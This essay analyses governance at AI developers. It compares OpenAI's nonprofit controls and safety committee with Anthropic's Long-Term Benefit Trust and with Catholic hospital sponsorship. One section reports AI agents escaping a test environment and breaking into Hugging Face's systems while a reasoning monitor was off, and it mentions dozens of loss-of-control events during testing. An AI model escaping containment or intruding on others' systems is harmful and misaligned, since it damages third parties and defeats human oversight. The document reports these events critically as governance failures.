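The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of stock called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, its board has the initiating powers to appoint and remove the company's directors, and no one else can appoint them.

The Class N shares also come with six blocking powers. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
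- amend the article of its certificate of incorporation that states its mission;
- sell material assets or agree to a "deemed liquidation event", which in company documents usually includes a merger or sale of control;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create or issue other stock that votes on directors, with some exceptions for Class B shares, such as those it issues to buy another company;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

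The nonprofit's list of powers resembles a Catholic sponsor's, covering documents, people and property. The company's board decides the budget, research plans, prices and customers, much as Lakeside's religious order leaves the dental programme to the hospital's board.

The Foundation also has an unusually strong right to resources, one that would have helped St. David's and Christ Hospital. OpenAI Group must provide the staff, technology and other services that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

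One weakness is that the Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares whenever it chooses. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice to California before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights. Giving up the shares would probably count as one of these, but the memorandum doesn't mention it explicitly.

### The mission-only rule and the committee

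Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its mission against profit. OpenAI Group's certificate makes an exception for safety and security issues, on which its directors may consider only the mission. If delaying a model would make it safer but lose $1 billion in sales, they must disregard the lost sales.

The exception applies only to matters of "safety and security", and OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it interprets that phrase. A decision to hold back a dangerous model clearly qualifies. A decision to accept a military contract or lobby against a safety law might not, in which case the directors can weigh profits as usual. Whoever classifies a decision therefore has considerable influence over its outcome.

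The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of OpenAI Group but may attend all its board meetings and see the information its directors receive. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

This last power matters because those thresholds are in the Preparedness Framework, a document that OpenAI wrote and can rewrite. It sets out which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company must do about them. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal advocates who opposed the restructuring, OpenAI had gone 17 months without updating the framework, despite promising to review it at least once a year. The framework didn't yet mention that OpenAI had become two organisations, and it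 had no specific safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, although OpenAI had already put a forthcoming model, Astra, in that category for hacking. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would update the framework and slow its training of models in the meantime.

### Certificate, contract or memorandum

The Foundation's rights are in several documents, and some of them are secret:

| Right | Where it stands | Public? |
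|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing directors; the six vetoes | Certificate of incorporation | Yes |
| Considering only the mission on safety and security | Certificate of incorporation | Yes |
| Committee's approval right over the company's safety decisions | Contract between the Foundation and the company | No |
| Details of the committee's authority | Foundation board resolution, September 2024 | No |
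| Free staff, technology and services | Support and Services Agreement | No |
| Second Foundation-only director; annual report; 21 days' notice | California memorandum | Yes |

In the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter, but the promise isn't in the certificate, so Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concludes that it doesn't legally bind the company.

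The committee's veto is the power most likely to matter in a crisis, and it depends on a contract that outsiders can't read. The Foundation is a party to the contract and a stockholder in the company, so it shouldn't have the trouble establishing standing to enforce it that Ben & Jerry's directors had. But nearly all the same people sit on both boards, so the Foundation and the company could easily agree to change the contract.

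California is the main check on this. OpenAI must promptly send the attorney general the contract and any material amendments, and must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major transactions and can take disputes over the memorandum to a San Francisco court. The memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it. The notice requirement doesn't let the attorney general veto a change, so the office would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or a judge to stop it.

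### Can investors remove the directors?

Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but it shares the power to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, the certificate also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12-month period.

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Not For Private Gain counts the Foundation's 26 per cent among the voting shares. If the Foundation votes against a removal, the required two-thirds of all votes must therefore come from the other 74 per cent, so about 90 per cent of those shares must support the removal (66.7 ÷ 74).

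Microsoft could block a removal by itself, because the other holders have only 47 per cent. If Microsoft supported a removal, it would also need the votes of about 84 per cent of the other holders' shares.

These sums use the stakes at closing. The Foundation's percentage falls when the company sells new shares to other people, and removal then becomes easier:

| Foundation's share of the votes | Share of the other votes needed for removal |
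|---|---|
| One-third | 100% |
| 26% | 90% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 15% | 78% |
| 10% | 74% |

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, up from $130 billion at closing, but didn't give a percentage. If the Foundation's ordinary shares did not count in a removal vote, the other shareholders would need only 67 per cent of their own shares, whatever the size of the Foundation's stake. They would also need fewer shares if the rule required two-thirds of the votes cast and some shareholders didn't vote.

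Even a successful vote to remove directors wouldn't give investors control of the board, because the Foundation would choose every replacement. The company appears to have nine directors, so investors could remove three of them at once and three more a year later. They could use these votes to punish directors who put the mission first, which might make others more cautious.

### A harder chief executive to dismiss

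The restructuring also changed the rule for dismissing the chief executive, which the board had used in 2023. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that dismissal now requires the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors. David Schizer, a law professor, described the change in his role as an expert witness for Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had sued Altman and the company over its move away from its nonprofit origins.

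Altman is the only employee on the board, so eight directors would vote on his dismissal. Six would have to agree, which means three could block it. The new rule wouldn't have changed the result in 2023, when all three directors from outside the company voted to dismiss him, but it makes a divided board much less likely to do so.

The Foundation can get around the rule, at least in principle. Suppose six of its 11 directors want a new chief executive, including the two who don't sit on the company's board. The other four would be two votes short of the six they need on that board. But if the Foundation decides by ordinary majority, the six could remove two company directors who disagree and appoint two who agree. The fight would be very public, and the staff could threaten to leave again.

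### Two formal delays

The trial of *Musk v. Altman* in a California federal court in spring 2026 produced the best evidence so far of how the committee works. Kolter testified on 12 May that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". It had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

The lawsuit doesn't seem to have changed the structure. Four months after Kolter testified, Not For Private Gain reported that the Foundation still held its Class N shares and that OpenAI hadn't amended the certificate.

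Kolter's testimony shows that the committee does use its power and that the company has complied, but it is weaker evidence of how much that power can achieve. OpenAI hasn't published which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result. Managers might well accept a two-day delay to finish a test, since it does the company little harm. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever given them an order they strongly opposed.

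The broadest criticism of these structures comes from Lévesque (2026), who compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?* and argues that all of them end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". The committee's delays to releases count slightly against that argument.

### Directors on both boards

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all but Kolter, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI says the overlap keeps the mission and commercial success moving together and avoids "fragmented governance". Trinity Health's leaders defended their mirror board in much the same way, and OpenAI's overlap shares that board's weakness.

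Two more directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. On 9 September Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board. His appointment met the memorandum's requirement for a second Foundation-only director about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by advocates who criticise the company, calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was partly a public relations move after a summer of bad news.

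That may be unfair to the choice of Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15 per cent risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI within three years and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Christiano also serves on the Safety and Security Committee. A company that wanted someone to simply approve its decisions would probably have picked someone else. But Christiano and Kolter have only two of the Foundation's 11 votes, so they can't use the Foundation's power over the company's directors without support from people who also sit on the company's board.

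Critics also point to directors' other business interests. According to the *Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally owned Cerebras shares. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to look into the Cerebras deal. In May 2026, another letter to Bonta, described by the Economic Security Project, asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether its governance was independent enough.

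The memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides which directors count as independent. If independence only means not working for OpenAI, every director except Altman qualifies.

The Foundation has its own financial interest. Its $200 billion stake loses value if investors think halting a release will hurt the company. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI says this ties the Foundation's resources to the value the company creates. Not For Private Gain warns that it will tempt the committee to favour speed. The mission-only rule forbids the committee to consider stockholders' financial interests, but committee members could tell themselves that a richer Foundation would do more good.

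### Who works for the committee?

The committee's members are part-time, and OpenAI has thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and they have worked on grants and general operations. In September it still had no chief executive.

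At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor replied that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". It is reasonable for the company to do the research, but the Foundation can't judge it without some experts of its own, just as Lakeside's sponsor couldn't rely on briefings from Lakeside's managers.

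The Foundation's board could fix this without anyone's permission, because it has the final say over what services it reasonably needs. If it hasn't asked for help, the most likely explanations are that the directors don't think they need it or are used to relying on the company's staff. The services agreement is secret, so outsiders can't check what the Foundation has received under it.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including the evaluator METR, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their findings could partly make up for the committee's lack of staff, provided the committee sees them in full and before a decision.

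### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until after Hugging Face had reported the attack.

Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. It later acknowledged that a system that monitors models' reasoning hadn't been running on these tests. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also got into other organisations' systems, but Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident the most serious.

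The power to halt a release was useless here because OpenAI hadn't released the models. The committee also has wider authority to oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment", and it could have required better monitoring of the tests. But internal tests, unlike releases, don't have to go to the committee for review first. The bishop of Phoenix was in a similar position when he discovered what Mercy Care Plan had been covering for years.

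It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation into the incident, which is sensible, but the committee may also need to examine what it should have noticed itself. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of the incident. This is more a suspicion than a finding, because staff may have continued the tests in a hurry to make money, which would break the rule, or because they misjudged the danger, which would not.

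### California sues both organisations

Bonta's office announced an investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. Fifteen states also demanded answers, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. On 16 November California sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group.

The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and put growth ahead of safety. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had told the state about more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing, but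 had publicly disclosed only 27.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court hasn't yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

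California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to ordinary businesses. It is asking the court to order safer practices and make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counted very many violations.

The lawsuit forces the Foundation to defend itself alongside the company it is supposed to oversee, for the conduct it was overseeing. If its directors concluded that the state was right, saying so could damage both defendants in court. But the case also shows that the attorney general is willing to go much further than the regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders that the memorandum provides for.

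### The first report and the share offering

The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and none had appeared when Not For Private Gain checked in September. Not For Private Gain wants the report to include the committee's contract, budget and staff, and each time the committee has delayed a model. The memorandum doesn't specify any of this, so OpenAI could comply with a much less informative report.

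Investors are also waiting for information, because OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public. It filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 (Scripps News, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year because of the company's safety and alignment work, calling it an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Stan, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, 2026). By December OpenAI was aiming to list in the first half of 2027 and, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped, had cut its current fundraising target to $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). OpenAI may have delayed the listing for safety reasons, but weak investor demand would also have been a good reason to wait.

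Selling $20 billion of new shares at that price would barely affect the Foundation's voting position, reducing a 26 per cent stake to about 25.6 per cent. A long series of such sales would matter more, as would any change to the Class N shares or the committee's contract to suit new investors. The Foundation can veto changes to the Class N shares, and Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the rights under both the shares and the contract will survive the listing.

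A listing would also let much smaller stockholders sue over the balance between profit and mission. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, stockholders would now need $25 billion of shares to sue. Once the shares trade publicly, Delaware's lower threshold of $2 million will apply. An AI safety charity could afford that, and so could an investor who thinks the directors care too much about safety. On safety decisions, though, the mission-only rule should give the directors a good defence.

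## How Anthropic's trust shares control with founders, employees and investors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share in the company, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect four of the seven directors. The founders elect the other three, and the trust has no part in most other shareholder votes. By contrast, Lakeside's religious order is the hospital's only corporate member, and the OpenAI Foundation has a large financial stake in OpenAI's company and chooses its whole board.

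### The 2023 design

Anthropic's board spent a year choosing the first five trustees before it announced the trust in 2023. The five included Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive who still chairs the trust, and Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic gave the trustees, who had no financial stake in the company, one-year terms and let them elect their own successors, as some Catholic sponsors do.

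At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Morley is a law professor at Yale, and Berger and Simmerman are law firm partners. All three helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they know it well but are not neutral.

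The trustees also have a right to advance notice of some major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else or of a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong. Notice gives the trustees time to lobby the directors or replace the ones they elected. But they have no general veto and cannot halt a release, as the OpenAI committee can. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. That seems true only indirectly, because the directors it elects could stop them.

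The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Foundation's own board decides what help is reasonable.

Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, who can sue if the trustees fail them. Anthropic's trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so its founding agreement has to specify who can sue the trustees. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can, and so can groups of stockholders that have owned enough of it for long enough. Investors might well sue if the trustees became too cautious, but it is harder to see who would sue if the trustees became too relaxed.

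The original terms allowed three ways to change the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow as the trust gained power. Anthropic called this third way a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong.

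### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. It filed its plans on 26 October 2026 and set the price at $83 a share on 18 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that the company raised a record $81.3 billion.

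Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document filed in October, describes "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
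| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General votes cover most shareholder decisions, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. If the founders vote together, public investors can't win any of those seats. The 50.1 per cent stays the same however many new shares Anthropic sells.

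The founders' control doesn't depend on their keeping most of their Anthropic stock either. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offering price, the seven together own roughly 9 per cent of the company. A founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still have a say in how the Class F share votes.

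At least four of the seven founders have to agree on how to cast the Class F votes. If they can't, those votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public investors could decide the result. For example, if the founders are deadlocked over a shareholder proposal and Class A shareholders vote 70 to 30 in favour, the Class F votes also split 70 to 30 and the proposal passes.

Two charities have also given the chief executive, Dario Amodei, irrevocable authority to vote their Anthropic shares, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Employees lose their Class E shares if they leave to work for a competitor.

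### When the founders leave

The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave first. Class A holders would then control the general votes, but the trust would still elect a majority of the board, because the Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

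At that point the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term that ends in a different year. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that companies once used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers. On a seven-member board, each group would have two or three directors. An investor who wanted to replace the directors chosen by Class A might have to win several elections and would still end up in the minority.

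Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its Class T share. If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. But those provisions leave a lot to the directors' judgement, and the new holder could appoint directors who judge differently.

### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

Before the offering, critics had trouble finding out how stockholders could overrule the trust. In the October analysis, loops found no rule allowing this in the certificate of incorporation then in force. The certificate allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the trust consented. So loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret, and called on Anthropic to publish it.

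Rijo reports that Anthropic made the trust agreement public in its October filing, along with an agreement among the founders. The new structure seems to have changed who can override the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) wrote that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz wrote that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees".

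On this account, the founders can't do it with Class F shares alone. They also need support from the employees, who use their Class E shares to vote on what Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, calls "specified protections". The founders would probably find it easy to win that support if they needed only half of the employees' votes, but if the rule required 90 per cent, a small group of worried safety researchers could protect the trust.

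The Class F share makes it very hard for investors to act without the founders. If a change to the trust needed 75 per cent of all general votes, Class A holders could supply at most 49.9 per cent. If the founders voted their 50.1 per cent in favour, the change would need another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of the Class A votes.

Employees may not be much of a check on popular founders. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the board in 2023, and Anthropic's employees could easily back their founders in a similar dispute. Their vote would be more useful if the founders were abandoning the mission, since some employees presumably joined because of it.

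### Three decisions

The people who can start a decision aren't always the people who can stop it:

| Decision | Who can start it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the chief executive | The trust's four directors, or the founders' three with one of them | Any four directors |
| Sell the company through a merger | Any four directors | The trust's four directors, or the founders through Class F |
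| Weaken the trust without its consent | The founders, with the employees | The founders, or enough of the employees |

The board can replace the chief executive, and the trust's directors have a majority of one on it. If the founders' three directors opposed the change, all four of the trust's directors would have to support it. The trustees could replace one who refused. The founders couldn't use their 50.1 per cent to keep Amodei in the job, because the Class F share has no vote on who fills the trust's seats. But they could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust, and the employees could threaten to resign, as OpenAI's did.

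On 7 October one seat was empty and the trust had only three directors in place, so a vote along these lines would have tied three to three. The certificate then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei would have had an obvious conflict over his own dismissal, but he wouldn't have needed to break the tie, because a tied motion fails.

A merger normally needs the approval of the board and then of the stockholders. The trust's directors could give the board's approval by themselves, but the founders could then reject the merger with their 50.1 per cent of the votes. If the founders wanted to sell, they might be unable to get a fourth vote on the board. A hostile buyer who bought every Class A share would spend more than a trillion dollars and get 49.9 per cent of the general votes and no say over the trust's four seats.

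This is better protection against a sale than most Catholic sponsors have, because two separate groups have to agree and the trustees have no shares to sell. The founders do have shares, but they can't act alone.

The trust itself is less secure. It can't block the override if the founders and employees meet the required majorities. The trustees could also agree to give up some of their powers. Under the 2023 terms, this now requires the stockholders' consent because the trust can elect a majority of the board. The founders can probably supply that consent with Class F.

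The trust can also weaken without any change to its documents. If trustees leave board seats empty, or fill them with people who rarely disagree with management, they keep all their legal powers but have little influence over the company.

### The argument for dividing control

Anthropic based its case for the trust on externalities, which are effects on people outside a transaction. Customers who dislike Anthropic's terms can negotiate or go elsewhere, but members of the public who might be harmed by a cyberattack or a dangerous AI system have no contract to negotiate. In an ordinary company, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Becoming a public benefit corporation allowed Anthropic's directors to consider people other than stockholders, but gave them no particular reason to. The trust is supposed to give them a reason by having people who don't profit from the company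 choose a majority of the directors.

Anthropic wanted the trust for extreme cases, such as making sure that managers test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them first. It never expected the trustees to run the business. It argued that safety and commercial success usually support each other, partly because research on the most advanced models is expensive.

Morley and colleagues defend the stockholders' override by arguing that the trust was new and its designers might have made mistakes. That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it is weaker now that the company is worth $1.5 trillion and its founders control more of the votes and have more to lose if the trustees disagree with them.

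Anthropic justifies the founders' share of control by arguing in its filing, as quoted by KSL, that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Class F protects the company from investors who care only about quarterly profits, but it does not protect the mission from the founders, which the trust is meant to do.

### Objections and replies

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early forum post, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reported some of the voting thresholds from the company's Delaware filings. It concluded that all the original concerns remained in some form, but described the absence of anything worse as mildly reassuring.

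Publishing the trust agreement answers the complaint about secrecy, though three years late. The override remains, but calling the trust "powerless" is too strong, because the trustees can change a majority of the board without asking anyone, and overruling them afterwards takes a coalition. Stokel-Walker (2026) also reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties. In an emergency, the trustees might be able to replace a majority of the board before their opponents could organise a vote.

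Mowshowitz complains instead that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its four current members are Shah, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None is known mainly for work on AI safety, although the filing lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have. Christiano, who had that background, has left the trust.

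Anthropic could reply that trustees choose directors and don't evaluate models. Bernanke led a central bank through a financial crisis and probably knows more than most AI researchers about how institutions behave under pressure. Still, somebody has to judge whether the directors are asking the right questions about a dangerous model. One of the trust's five seats is empty, so the trustees could meet most of this objection by appointing someone who can make that judgment.

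Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to choose the first trustees. Frazier thinks this could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

Only Shah remains of the original five trustees, so the founders' first choices no longer dominate the trust. But the original trustees chose their successors, and the rules require trustees to consult the company's directors and chief executive about every appointment. The directors and chief executive can't veto a candidate, but consulting them can prevent a bad choice. It also gives Amodei a chance to argue against a candidate who might one day vote to replace the directors who support him.

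Frazier also found no explicit rule in the filing that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model. By default, the board has authority over the whole company, so it could take over that decision at any time. But executives usually make product decisions unless the board tells them not to, and the trustees may hear about a release only when it is too late to change any directors. According to Popular AI, the filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. With four votes, the trust's directors could fix this by requiring the board's approval before Anthropic releases certain models.

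Another doubt is how long the directors' commitment would last if safety became very expensive. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), Frazier and Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies companies with unequal voting rights, discuss what would make such a commitment durable. Anthropic can point out that its trustees have no shares and that public investors can't remove the directors the trustees choose. But the directors and managers don't all have the same protection. For example, a fall in the share price could cost each founder billions of dollars, even if it didn't affect their votes.

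OpenAI's rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions is stronger on this point than the duty of Anthropic's directors to balance competing interests. A paper described by Fortune nevertheless argues that Anthropic's structure is preferable to OpenAI's, though neither has solved the underlying conflict.

### What the trust has done so far

The trust has mostly appointed directors to Anthropic's board. In October, the directors it had chosen were the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Two of them, Liddell and Narasimhan, are the only members of the board's safety and risk committee, the committee closest to the trust's purpose.

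The trust has also replaced most of its own members. Bernanke joined in the summer of 2026, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported Stubbs's appointment in October. Anthropic says the trust's other work is advising the company's board and leaders. *Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report*, in which the company assesses its progress towards its mission, ends with two pages of commentary from the trust.

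There is no well-known case of the trust removing a director or publicly opposing management. Its private advice may have changed some decisions, but outsiders can't tell how often. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, has two formal delays on record.

Less reassuringly, the trust let its board majority lapse for months. Jay Kreps, who held one of its four seats, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees hadn't replaced him by 7 October, which left their appointees in only three of the six occupied seats. In September, while his seat was vacant, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' new voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

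The trust's directors may well have supported the plan, since it also keeps control away from outside investors. But a mission body that took its majority seriously should have filled the seat before the company redistributed the votes.

The trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She is a founder, the chair of the board and the chief executive's sister. The trustees can still elect anyone they choose to their four board seats, provided they find the candidates themselves.

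## Writing reserved powers for an AI developer

Anthropic's trustees choose most of the company's directors but can't veto the release of a model. The OpenAI Foundation's committee can veto a release, but the company can run internal tests without asking it first. The founder of a new AI company could try to close both gaps by listing in advance each decision that needs approval, as Catholic sponsors do.

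Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Catholic hospital sponsors with the bodies that oversee AI companies, so the one made here has not been tested by outside criticism. *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures* (2026) addresses a related question, what the Church can contribute to AI regulation, but is mostly a warning. Priests abused children for decades, and the article attributes the Church's failure to learn and act to secrecy, obedience and deference to clergy.

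### What legal scholars add

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, study "mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override a company's investors for the sake of a mission. Ben & Jerry's is the only example they know of from before OpenAI and Anthropic. Nonprofit hospitals don't fit because they have no investors. Catholic hospitals owned by for-profit chains come closer, since a bishop can block some decisions at a business that belongs to investors, but Rome appoints the bishop, so he doesn't choose his own successor.

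Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025) discusses "amoral drift", a slide from social purpose towards profit caused partly by employees who own shares.

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. Ben & Jerry's directors announced in 2021 that they would end sales in the West Bank, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed. Unilever then gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 lost their seats and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors.

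Two failures can't show how often this happens, and Ben & Jerry's directors had worked with Unilever for two decades without an open fight. But their agreement made the avoidable mistake of dividing power by subject. It gave the directors power over the social mission and the brand, and gave Unilever power over finance and operations. A licence to sell ice cream arguably belongs under all four. OpenAI's phrase "safety and security" has a similar problem, since many AI projects raise such issues. A list of events, such as starting a training run, leaves less to argue about.

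In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), Eldar and Ørberg distinguish nonprofits that control a business for its income from those that control it to keep it to a social purpose. The foundation that controls the Danish company Novo Nordisk wants it to earn money, so the foundation's mission rarely conflicts with investors' interests. The profits of Danish companies are therefore a weak guide for an AI foundation that may have to give up profit.

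### Acts that leave records

A hospital can find tubal ligations by searching its procedure codes, but an AI developer has no similar code for identifying a model that has become too dangerous. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the measurement depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the results. Tests can also miss a problem entirely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared only once staff began using a model built for long tasks. The company paused access and wrote new tests. The limits also change quickly, which is how OpenAI's Preparedness Framework fell out of date.

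But Catholic rules need judgment too, as the disagreement between the hospital and the bishop in Phoenix showed. A drafter can separate the event that brings a decision to the mission body from the judgment that follows. Events such as starting a training run, giving staff a new model or switching off a monitor are hard to dispute because the company's computers record them, whereas people can argue for weeks about whether a model is unreasonably dangerous.

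Thresholds will still become outdated. A fixed limit on computing power, unlike the bishops' money limits, would become looser over time because developers learn to build better models with the same amount of computing.

### Bishops, attorneys general and courts

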